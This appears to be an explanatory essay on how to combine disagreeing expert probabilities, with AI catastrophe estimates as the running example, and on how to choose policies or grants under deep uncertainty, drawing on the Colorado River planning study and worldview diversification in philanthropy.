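o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p/(1 − p)

The concerned camp's odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the sceptics' are 0.0012/0.9988, or about 0.0012. The square root of their product is about 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7 percent. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 10.06 percent, about six times as high, and neither camp holds either estimate.

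Each formula has a property that the other lacks. With the linear average, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts gave that event. This is useful because, as Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, whoever sets the agenda cannot change the pooled chance of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. When there are more than two possible outcomes, linear averages are the only formulas that have this property and also leave a unanimous opinion unchanged.

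The result of geometric pooling can change when someone divides up the outcomes differently. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew describe two people who both give a 50 percent chance of no rain. One thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain, and the other thinks the reverse. Pooling over "rain" and "no rain" gives 50 percent for no rain, but pooling over "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain" gives about 51.5 percent.

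That difference is small here, but it can be large when camps fear different things. Suppose the concerned camp's 20 percent is made up of 19.9 percent for an AI takeover and 0.1 percent for human misuse of AI, while the sceptics' 0.12 percent is made up of 0.01 percent for takeover and 0.11 percent for misuse. Geometric pooling over takeover, misuse and no catastrophe then gives a total risk of about 0.6 percent instead of 1.7, even though each camp's own total is unchanged.

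The advantage of geometric pooling is that new evidence has the same effect whether the experts learn it before pooling or the outsider applies it afterwards. Suppose both camps consider a new finding ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each camp multiplies its odds by ten, which raises the concerned camp's probability to 71.4 percent and the sceptics' to 1.2 percent.

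| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 36% | 53% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 15% |

Someone who controlled when the finding came out could move the linear average by 17 points. Dietrich and List consider such opportunities for manipulation a good reason to want formulas without this flaw.

Elkin and Pettigrew are less troubled, because experts who thought the evidence more likely arguably deserve more weight once it arrives. Suppose the finding had a 50 percent chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 5 percent chance otherwise. The concerned camp would have given it a 14 percent chance and the sceptics about 5 percent. Updating first and then giving the concerned camp 73 percent of the weight produces the same 53 percent as pooling first. An outsider who uses linear averages can avoid the inconsistency by adjusting the weights after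 each piece of evidence, though few published averages include this adjustment.

### Which formula to use

Dietrich and List think linear averaging is justified as a fair way to represent a group, but not as a way to find the truth. That seems slightly too harsh. If an outsider knew that one camp's figure was exactly right and thought both camps equally likely to be right, the average, 10.06 percent, would be the correct probability. But outsiders rarely know that either camp is right, and not knowing which to believe doesn't justify treating them as equally likely to be right.

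Both averages also work better when experts have the same evidence than when each has different evidence. If several experts each say 90 percent because they found different signs of danger, their combined evidence may justify more than 90 percent. For such cases, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them, and correcting for the information the experts all started with. For two experts and a single yes-or-no event, this means multiplying their odds and dividing by the odds they both started from.

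| Formula applied to 20% and 0.12% | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Linear average | 10.06% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |
| Multiplication, if both started from 50% | 0.03% |
| Multiplication, if both started from 1% | 2.9% |

The third result is lower than either camp's estimate because both camps moved down from 50 percent, and the formula treats these moves as two independent reasons for reassurance. Multiplication is a poor choice here, since the two groups had read and discussed much of the same material. The more serious problem between camps is that the formula requires a shared starting probability, and these camps reasoned from different comparisons and did not have one.

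### Experts who decline to answer

Suppose 100 experts receive a question, 60 answer with an average of 10 percent, and 40 decline. If an outsider counts the refusals as zeros, the average is 6 percent. Ignoring the refusals gives 10 percent, but assumes that the 40 would have answered much like the 60. Without that assumption, the average for all 100 could be anywhere from 6 percent, if the 40 would all have said zero, to 46 percent, if they would all have said 100.

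A follow-up question can narrow this range. An expert who will not name a probability may still agree that it is below 5 percent. If all 40 did, the average for the whole group would be between 6 and 8 percent. Low response rates make the range much wider. About one in ten of the people Field invited to the survey of AI experts took part. If a survey with that response rate got an average probability of 10 percent, the average for everyone invited could be anything from about 1 to 91 percent.

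The range from 6 to 46 percent makes sense only if the 40 have undisclosed probabilities. Some of them may say that no such number exists, because the question rests on a false assumption or leaves out something the answer depends on. In that case, there is no average for the whole group. The outsider should report that 60 experts gave an average of 10 percent, and that 40 rejected the question and why. If many of them give the same reason, rewording the question will probably help more than any statistical correction.

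### Experts who answer different questions

Experts may also give probabilities for different things, and sometimes the missing probabilities follow logically from the ones they gave. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, one climate scientist gives a 10 percent chance that the sea will rise by less than 1 centimetre in ten years and a 30 percent chance that it will rise by 1 to 2 centimetres. These answers commit her to a 60 percent chance of a larger rise, which she has not mentioned. Her colleague gives 50 percent to a rise of 1 to 2 centimetres and 40 percent to a larger one, which leaves 10 percent for a rise of less than 1 centimetre. Averaging the completed sets gives 10, 40 and 50 percent for the three outcomes, from smallest rise to largest.

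Logic helps less when one expert gives 80 percent to the first of three outcomes, another gives 80 percent to the third, and neither gives any other probabilities. Pettigrew (2022) finds that far fewer methods exist for such cases and that those methods have undesirable features. His own proposal spreads each expert's remaining 20 percent evenly over the other two outcomes, so the linear average becomes 45, 10 and 45 percent. This is reasonable if the experts' answers are merely incomplete. But if an expert left out a probability because she thinks the question is meaningless, the formula assigns her an opinion she has refused to hold.

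Another approach is to pool probabilities for fewer propositions. The classic theorems assume that a group that gives probabilities to two events must also give one to every combination of them. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* drops this assumption. A committee might care about the chances of rain and of a rise in interest rates, but have no use for the chance of "rain or a rise in interest rates". An outsider to a framing dispute can do the same, pooling only the few propositions that both camps accept.

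Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, suggest pooling the basic propositions first and letting the results constrain the others. The order can matter a great deal. In the nuclear waste example, the engineer gave a 1 percent chance that water would reach the canisters, and the hydrologist gave 50 percent. Suppose they also give 10 and 60 percent chances, respectively, that wet canisters would contaminate a well. Multiplying each expert's two estimates gives overall risks of 0.1 and 30 percent, which average about 15 percent. Averaging each step first gives 25.5 percent for the water and 35 percent for the contamination, and multiplying these gives about 9 percent. The second method at least shows the government which step each expert is worried about.

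### Weighting experts by performance

Equal weights are hard to defend if some experts are much better than others at judging uncertainty. The best-tested alternative is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. *Expert Elicitation* explains that the model uses target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

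For each quantity, experts usually give a middle estimate, a low value that they think the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. The organisers then score each expert's answers to the calibration questions for statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures whether the true values fall inside and outside the expert's ranges about as often as they should. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower, so an expert can't do well by saying that almost anything is possible. The organisers multiply the two scores to set each expert's weight on the target questions.

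In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They weighted experts by their performance on about 80 percent of each study's calibration questions, then tested the weights on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. About three quarters of the experts had such poor statistical accuracy that a standard test would reject their stated probabilities.

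Luck does not seem to explain the differences. The researchers shuffled the answers among the experts in each study 1,000 times, which should make no difference if all the experts are equally good. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95 percent of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce that result in two or three studies.

Cooke and colleagues also warn against the common mistake of averaging the ends of experts' ranges. Suppose one expert is 90 percent sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another is 90 percent sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps most of the weight near both original ranges, so a reader can still see that there are two opinions.

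Choosing the calibration questions is the hard part in a framing dispute. Even in a study of ice sheets, where the experts shared a subject, agreeing on the questions took longer than writing them. The weights given to experts can also be unstable. When the researchers calculated them from different subsets of that study's 16 questions, only eight of the 20 experts ever received any weight, and seven of those eight received all of it with some subsets and none with others.

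Rival camps could argue over which test questions should set their performance weights. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts were more accurate on questions about AI benchmarks, but neither group was more accurate across all the resolved questions. If one set of test questions gave the concerned camp 80 percent of the weight and another gave it 20 percent, the linear average of the camps' estimates would be 16 percent with the first set and 4 percent with the second. Performance weights can help when both camps accept the test questions before anyone knows the scores, and agree that success on them is evidence of accuracy on the target question. Without that agreement, camps that dispute which questions matter will also dispute the weights.

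### Keeping more than one probability

An outsider can also choose not to reduce the answers to one number. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler propose representing a disagreement by the set of probabilities the experts hold. For the two AI camps, the set contains 0.12 percent, which is the lower probability, and 20 percent, which is the upper probability.

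Their main argument is that averaging can destroy something the experts agree on. Two meteorologists disagree about tomorrow's rain and about a biased coin that someone will toss today:

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 40% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Heads | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Rain and heads | 8% | 33% | 20.5% |

Both forecasters believe that the coin has nothing to do with the weather, so each gets the bottom figure by multiplying the other two. The averages don't fit that rule, because 47.5 percent of 40 percent is 19 percent and the averaged bottom figure is 20.5. The averages imply that the chance of rain is about 51 percent after heads and 45 percent after tails, so it would be worth paying to learn how the coin landed before deciding whether to take an umbrella. Keeping the two sets of figures separate preserves the forecasters' agreement that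 the coin is irrelevant.

Reporting only the interval between the extremes is simpler but loses information. Elkin and Wheeler add two more forecasters, one who thinks heads makes rain more likely and one who thinks it makes rain less likely. The intervals for rain, heads, and rain given heads stay the same, although the group no longer agrees that the coin is irrelevant to rain. An interval of 0.12 to 20 percent for AI catastrophe would also mislead readers into thinking the experts' estimates are spread between those figures, when the study deliberately brought together two groups from opposite ends.

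A set of probabilities has its own weakness, because one eccentric participant can widen it. If a single participant says 99 percent, the upper probability becomes 99 percent, however many others disagree, so the outsider still has to decide whose answers to include. But using a set offers a response to one criticism of pooling, that a combined probability is likely to look more precise than the evidence justifies. Elkin, in a paper on precaution and expert disagreement, attributes this criticism to the philosopher Martin Peterson and argues that a rule based on a broader conception of probability escapes it.

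### The case against using AI extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, whether it is one person's or an average. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and these forecasts cannot provide one. A company that has to stop releasing its AI models openly, for example, can fairly ask where the number came from. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and they accept such forecasts as an academic activity.

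They consider three possible bases for estimating the risk from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents involving similar drivers, but there is no comparable record for AI. We can learn little from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. For asteroids, scientists can combine thousands of observed small impacts with physical theory to estimate how often a catastrophic one will occur, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and in the 2022 tournament the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent.

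Forecasters with good records might still deserve trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary records cannot show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it. The other reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this habit changes only one forecast in a hundred, and usually makes even that forecast only slightly less accurate.

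They calculate that under logarithmic scoring, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster comes out ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion. These numbers grow roughly as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, where ε is the lowest probability that the second forecaster will report, here 0.01.

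These figures assume that the two people forecast different events, so luck on ordinary forecasts outweighs the tiny difference between them. If they forecast the same events, they get identical scores on 99 percent of them, and that luck cancels out. Under logarithmic scoring, the better forecaster's average advantage is then about ε²/4 per event, with a standard deviation of about ε/2. The required number of events falls to about 10.8/ε², or roughly 100,000, and the Brier score needs a similar number. About 1,000 of those events would need to have true probabilities below 1 percent.

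Nobody has a record like that on AI, so the conclusion still holds after the correction, at least for small exaggerations. It is less convincing for large ones. Someone who gives a 20 percent chance to each of 20 independent events has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing none of them happen. A habit of rating tiny risks at 20 percent would therefore show up quickly if the forecaster made enough comparable predictions. The concerned camp's figure is hard to check mainly because few events resemble an AI catastrophe, not because scoring rules are too weak.

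Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions on AI. That may be a sound rule for deciding whom governments must convince, but an outsider who wants to know how large the risk is needs to consider errors in both directions.

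### Hickman's reply

Hickman (2024), who discloses working for Metaculus, defends the use of numbers in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. People who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, but they use words such as "negligible" or "very unlikely", which different readers understand very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that suit a range of possible estimates. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what range they have in mind.

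Changes in a forecast can also be informative. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Meanwhile, some headlines said Russia would not invade.

One of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows why numbers are useful. A sceptic thinks the risk from AI is one in a million, gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1 percent chance, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting estimate. Hickman calls the change tenfold, so "one in a thousand" is probably a slip for "one in a hundred thousand". If the sceptic had said "extremely unlikely" and then "still very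 unlikely", nobody could have found the mistake.

Hickman is right that numbers make disagreements easier to examine, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number still needs justification. A minister can use each camp's probability to ask better questions without treating it as a measurement. The Ukraine forecasts do not show that people can estimate the risk of extinction, because invasions have many precedents and those forecasts could be checked within months.

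### Belief and plausibility

Lohn agrees that single probabilities are a poor way to describe AI risk, but wants to replace them with more informative numbers. If you had seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and judged only by those, you would give a star a probability of one in three. In Lohn's terms, the belief in a star is one in six, because one side is known to have a star, and the plausibility is four in six, because two sides are known to be blank. The two numbers differ because you have not seen the other three sides.

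For AI, this means asking experts how likely a catastrophe is and also how strong the evidence is for and against it. Two experts who both say 25 percent may judge the evidence very differently. One might think that a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe, that three quarters points against it, and that more research would add nothing. The other might think that the evidence splits the same way but that there is hardly any of it, so more research is badly needed.

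The questions are more useful than the arithmetic. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined belief is 32 percent and the plausibility is 100 percent. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2 percent for both belief and plausibility, and another gives 3 percent for belief and 32 percent for plausibility. Lohn turns the answers back into a probability by dividing the evidence for an event by all the evidence for and against it. This can also mislead, because an expert who has slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it gets a probability of 100 percent. Lohn admits that the rules can produce strange and varied results, and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable.

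### Which objections apply to all pooling

Some of these objections also apply to pooled forecasts of inflation or crop yields. No formula can remove an error that all the experts share, and correlated opinions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Every pooled figure depends on who was invited and who replied. But inflation is measured every month, so people can detect a biased panel by comparing its forecasts with the results.

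Rare catastrophes lack comparable events, and exaggerated risks are difficult to detect. These are objections to individual estimates, whether or not anyone pools the estimates. They also rule out the best method of weighting experts, because nobody can set enough relevant test questions.

The need to justify a decision publicly counts most heavily against pooling estimates across camps. Someone who gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe can explain why, and so can someone who gives 0.12 percent. The only reason anyone can give for believing 10.06 percent is that it is halfway between them. A minister who defends a law with that figure has no argument when a critic asks why the risk is not 5 or 15 percent.

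### When to publish the answers separately

An outsider should show the camps' answers separately whenever the pooled figure depends mainly on the pooling formula or on who was invited. Checking this takes a few minutes. The table compares the AI camps with two invented camps that are much closer together.

| | Camps at 12% and 18% | Camps at 0.12% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average, equal numbers | 15.0% | 10.1% |
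| Geometric mean of odds, equal numbers | 14.7% | 1.7% |
| Linear average, three quarters from the lower camp | 13.5% | 5.1% |
| Linear average, three quarters from the higher camp | 16.5% | 15.0% |

For the first pair, "about 15 percent" is a fair summary if both camps answered the same question. For the second, the result depends on the organiser's choices. Even the median would depend on the panel's makeup. If every member of each camp gave that camp's figure, a panel of 11 sceptics and 10 concerned experts would have a median of 0.12 percent, and replacing one sceptic with a concerned expert would raise it to 20 percent.

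A report on the second pair should give each camp's median and range, how many people answered, how the organisers chose them, how many declined and why, and the main reason for the gap between the camps. If a regulation or a spreadsheet requires a single figure, the report should name the formula used to combine the answers and show the result of at least one other formula beside it.

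## Choosing an action or a grant without settling the dispute

A minister who receives a separate answer from each camp, with no pooled figure, still has to decide what to do. Governments usually try to predict what will happen, then choose the action that suits the prediction. When the camps cannot agree on a prediction, the minister can instead start with the possible actions and ask which would turn out tolerably well whichever camp is right.

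### Deep uncertainty

This approach comes from research on "deep uncertainty", a term that Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defined in 2003. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, uncertainty is deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of these:

- which model describes how the main forces in a system affect each other
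- which probabilities to give the important variables
- how to weigh and value the possible outcomes

Estimate disputes are often only about the probabilities, but in a framing dispute the camps also tend to disagree about the models or about which outcomes matter. For example, the two camps on obesity have different models of why people gain fat, and geneticists and ecologists care about different effects of a GM crop.

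*Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, describes a level of uncertainty at which people can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. This may be because nobody knows enough about the system, or because the decision makers disagree about the ranking. More research may help with a lack of knowledge but do nothing to resolve the disagreement.

### Robust decision making on the Colorado River

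Lempert's method, robust decision making, grew out of an argument at RAND about war games. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations gave insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the model to predict. Robust decision making addresses this objection by running an imperfect model thousands of times on different assumptions to find out when a plan would fail.

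One of its largest applications was to the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 compact divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year equally between four upstream and three downstream states. (An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river with them, began a study of whether the river could meet demand for the next 50 years. They went through these steps:

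1. They framed the decision by listing goals, possible actions, uncertainties and a model to connect them. One goal was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Another was for at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year, averaged over ten years, to reach the downstream states.
2. They tested current management in many futures. They took river flows from historical records, evidence of the ancient climate and climate models, and combined them with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate. This gave 23,508 futures, which they simulated month by month to 2060. Nobody had to say which was likeliest.
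3. They used statistical software to find a short description of the futures in which the plan failed. The downstream states were in danger if the long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record.
4. They compared ways to reduce the danger, such as conservation, reusing wastewater and desalination. One package gave priority to reliable supply and another to the environment. A third contained every measure from either package, and a fourth only the measures that appeared in both.
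5. They made the packages adaptive. A simulated manager checked the reservoirs and recent flows every year, and paid for the next measure only when they fell below a set level.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* explains that planners can repeat the cycle until they settle on a robust strategy, one that does fairly well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures. Economists do something similar when they test an interest-rate rule in several rival models.

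The study found that current management could fail both groups of states in many futures, and it identified measures worth starting soon because they would cause little regret in any future. The idea behind the fourth package is useful in any framing dispute, because someone who cared mainly about water supply and someone who cared mainly about rivers could both support the package without agreeing on which mattered more.

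The study did not settle who should use less water. The river's operating rules expire at the end of 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation used the same general approach to compare replacements. Its *P26 DEIS Appendix E* explains that scientists expect a drier river but have no agreed way to put probabilities on how much drier. The Bureau's draft review, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), found several ways to balance the river if conditions improve, but in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs.

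When the draft came out in January 2026, the seven states had no deal. Native News Online's *Feds release draft long-term plans for Colorado River management* reports that the downstream states wanted all seven to share mandatory cuts in dry years. The upstream states replied that they already used much less water and should not have to cut further. No simulation can show which position is fair. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), published in July after more than two years of consultation, identifies a preferred alternative but describes it as a basis for guidelines that "may eventually be developed".

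Analysts also have to use judgment in choosing which futures to test. *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*, from Aspen Journalism, reports that some experts said the draft's flow estimates did not allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring. If analysts test a plan in 900 wet futures and 100 dry ones, it can succeed in 90 percent of them and still fail in every drought. The 90 percent depends on which futures the analysts chose, so it is not the probability that the plan will succeed. An outsider should ask each camp which futures are missing, and look at where the plan fails before looking at its success rate.

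### A worked example of regret

A minister with two camps and three options does not need 23,508 futures. Suppose the decision is whether farmers may grow a GM grass. Camp A judges the grass by what it does to wild plants, and Camp B by what it does for farmers. Following A means a ban, and following B means unrestricted sale. The hedge is a licence for a few regions, with buffer strips and yearly surveys. The minister's staff estimate what each would cost, in millions of dollars:

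| | Cost if A's framing is right | Cost if B's framing is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (follow A) | 10 | 60 | 55 |
| Unrestricted sale (follow B) | 100 | 5 | 90 |
| Limited licence (hedge) | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action available in the same circumstances. If A's framing is right, the best action is the ban, at 10, so the regret is 90 for unrestricted sale and 20 for the licence. If B's is right, the best action is unrestricted sale, at 5, so the regret is 55 for the ban and 15 for the licence. The minimax regret rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, and here that action is the licence.

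The licence also does well on average. If the minister gives A's framing a weight of w, between 0 and 1, the expected costs are 60 − 50w for the ban, 5 + 95w for unrestricted sale and 20 + 10w for the licence. The licence is cheapest whenever w is between about 18 and 67 percent. A minister who gives A's framing a weight of 30 percent and a colleague who gives it 60 percent can therefore both approve the licence without agreeing on a single weight.

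Checking the averages as well as the regrets is worthwhile, because minimax regret can recommend a poor compromise. If the licence cost 45 and 40 instead, its largest regret would be 35, still the smallest of the three, but it would not have the lowest average cost at any weight. The ban would cost less when the weight on A is above about 38 percent, and unrestricted sale would cost less when it is below that.

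The rule's choice also depends on which options are listed. Suppose a consultant adds a drastic scheme to the original table that would bring a net gain of 40 if A's framing is right and cost 200 if B's is. The best result under A's framing is now a gain of 40, so the licence's largest regret rises to 70 while the ban's stays at 55. The rule switches from the licence to the ban because of an option nobody wants. Comparing expected costs avoids this problem, so a minister who uses regret should look closely at who drew up the list.

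In real studies, as in the table, hedges often do well because they are never far from the best action. An early application of robust decision making compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 possible futures. The combination did better unless markets adopted new technology smoothly and climate change did little damage. In those futures the tax alone did better, but by relatively little.

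### When the camps dispute the scale

The main objection to the table is that it puts both camps' costs in dollars. Camp A may say that no sum of money expresses the loss of a wild species. Camp B may say that the staff counted lost income but ignored what happens to a family that loses its farm. If B is right and the second column should be ten times as large, the licence is cheapest only when the weight on A is between about 68 and 95 percent, and the minimax-regret choice is then unrestricted sale. The licence remains the minimax-regret choice only if the second column is multiplied by a number between about 0.36 and 6.

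Changing the scale can even reverse the answer. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the 2023 study of AI sceptics, described this problem in comparing help for people with help for chickens. It considered one view on which a chicken's life counts for at least 1 percent as much as a human's, and another on which it counts for nothing.

Suppose a funder gives the first view a 10 percent chance. If it measures value in human lives, a chicken is worth at least 0.1 percent of a human on average, and chickens are so cheap to help that most of the money would probably go to them. If it measures value in chicken lives, a human is worth up to 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. The average is then astronomical too, so the money goes to people. Changing the unit changes who gets the money, even though the views and their probabilities stay the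 same.

A minister can avoid part of the problem by keeping the scales separate. Moving from the ban to the licence adds 20 on A's scale and subtracts 40 on B's. Moving from unrestricted sale to the licence adds 15 on B's scale and subtracts 70 on A's. People who cannot put a price on a species may still be able to say whether a particular exchange is worth making. The minister can also drop any option that is worse than another on both scales without deciding anything about values. This table has no such option, so someone still has to choose.

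The camps can also avoid a common scale by each setting a limit that no option may breach. If Camp A says "no more than 50 on our scale" and Camp B says "no more than 30 on ours", only the licence meets both. ENR's *Reclamation Draft EIS Maps Post-2026 Operations for Colorado River Dams* reports that the Bureau compared its plans for the Colorado partly in this way, by how often the reservoirs stayed above set levels. But a camp that sees the table first can choose a limit that rules out every option except its favourite. Camp A could set its limit at 15, which only the ban would meet, but the ban breaches Camp B's limit, so no option would be left. The camps should therefore name their limits before anyone scores the options, and agree on what happens if no option meets them all, as might happen on the river in a severe drought.

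The last resort is to let the public or its representatives decide the values openly. Voters can decide how much more to pay for food to keep a gene out of wild grass, though they can't settle how far pollen travels. The ballot should state that trade-off and include both camps' estimates of what the extra spending would achieve. A vote also requires agreement on who gets to vote, which some disputes lack. The downstream states on the Colorado River have far more people than the upstream ones, so a vote of everyone in the basin would favour the downstream states, and the upstream states would have little reason to accept it.

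### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Often the camps do not need a common scale because they already support the same policy for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) gives the example of people who want to protect endangered species. Some think we have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine, but they can all vote for the same law. The AI camps' shared support for independent audits is an agreement of this kind.

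Sunstein thinks courts depend on such agreements. Judges have many cases and little time, disagree about basic principles, and have to keep working together. So they agree on who wins and on a narrow reason for it, and leave the theory out. The abstract of *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) adds that when they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. This is roughly the reverse of the common advice to settle principles first.

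He also quotes Stephen Breyer on why the commission that wrote the US sentencing guidelines relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishments. Breyer said the commission couldn't work one out because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. He said anyone who doubts this should try ranking all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and comparing lists with friends.

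People can also agree on a principle and disagree about cases, which Sunstein treats as a different sort of agreement. Legislators who cannot agree on how safe a factory must be may pass a law requiring "a margin of safety" and leave an agency to settle the dispute over what that means. An outsider who hears that both camps support "responsible use" of a GM crop should ask whether both would approve a particular licence.

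Agreement on a measure can also break down, usually when the reasons behind it no longer support the same choice. If an endangered beetle turns out to have no medical use and no noticeable role in its ecosystem, only the people who believe in duties to nature still have their reason to save it. A budget cut can also divide the three groups, who could all support protecting 100 species but would choose different ones if the money covered only 20. They may even disagree about whether the law has failed, since one group counts species and another counts medicines.

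Sunstein accepts that these agreements have disadvantages and that courts sometimes need deeper principles. As a simple precaution, a minister can ask each camp to write down what it expects the measure to achieve and what would make it withdraw support, so that the minister knows which events will reopen the dispute. Choosing measures that are easy to reverse also helps, because an agreement without shared reasons gives little guidance on what to do when circumstances change.

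### Backing one camp or splitting the budget

A funder, unlike a minister deciding on a ban, can divide its money. It can back the camp it thinks most likely to be right, split the budget between camps, or pay for research that would help show which is right.

The case for backing one camp is better than it may seem. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), sets it out in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) before arguing against it. He points out that investors spread their money because losing everything would ruin them, while a foundation that does no good with a grant suffers nothing comparable, so it can bet everything on the option with the highest expected value.

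That option may not be the one favoured by the camp most likely to be right. Karnofsky cites an estimate by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that its top malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages could spare more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life were 25 percent better for two years, the equivalent of a year of hen life would cost about one cent. For someone who values a year of hen life as much as a year of human life, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Even if this view had only a 10 percent chance of being right, the campaigns would be the better choice.

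Karnofsky nevertheless recommended "worldview diversification", putting significant resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible. One reason is diminishing returns. He guessed that in some fields, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the best is five times as good as each of the others. Spending a tenth of the budget on each achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while spending everything on the best achieves 2 × 5 = 10. On these assumptions, spending everything on the best worldview does more good only if it is more than nine times as good as each of the others. The argument therefore gives little reason to diversify to someone who thinks the ratio is 10,000, as Karnofsky acknowledges.

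Karnofsky's next reason does not require comparing the worldviews on one scale. If people with different values made an agreement before any of them knew who would be rich, they might agree that whoever got the money should spend some of it on each person's cause. With the same diminishing returns, the rich one would lose about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the others would gain far more. Karnofsky adds that a foundation working in several fields can change direction quickly if it changes its mind, advise more kinds of donors, and get more chances to learn whether its judgment is good.

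The foundation has since changed its emphasis. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now says the strongest argument for diversifying is that some worldviews have no shared scale. The foundation divides money among four worldviews, covering global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals, according to how credible it finds each one overall. It accepts that this will not maximise good by any single standard. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that the foundation directed over $1 billion in 2025.

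A funder can split its money unequally between worldviews. In 2018 Open Philanthropy called an even split "blunt and unprincipled", though useful as a starting point, and expected to put at least half its money behind worldviews focused on the long-term future. Each share would have its own standard for judging grants. Open Philanthropy also proposed allocating money as if the worldviews could trade with each other, so that one with an exceptional opportunity could get more. In its example, a funder that mostly helps chickens finds a way to improve two million years of human life for $1 million, and should probably fund it even if its usual calculations still favour the chickens.

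Small donors have less reason to split their giving between causes. Karnofsky did not recommend splitting to someone giving $100,000 a year, because such a donor will not exhaust any cause's best opportunities. An argument in *The Train to Crazy Town*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, could also apply to large funders. If most of society neglects a good cause, giving everything to that cause may be the best way to diversify society's total spending. Even Coefficient Giving's billion dollars is about 0.001 percent of world output. But a billion dollars is a lot for a field with a few dozen researchers, so a funder should compare its budget with the size of the field rather than the world economy.

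### Paying for a test

Funders can also pay to narrow the dispute. Open Philanthropy said it would consider funding research on the relative merits of its worldviews, and later planned a team for "worldview investigations" to examine and invite debate on the disputable views behind its choice of causes.

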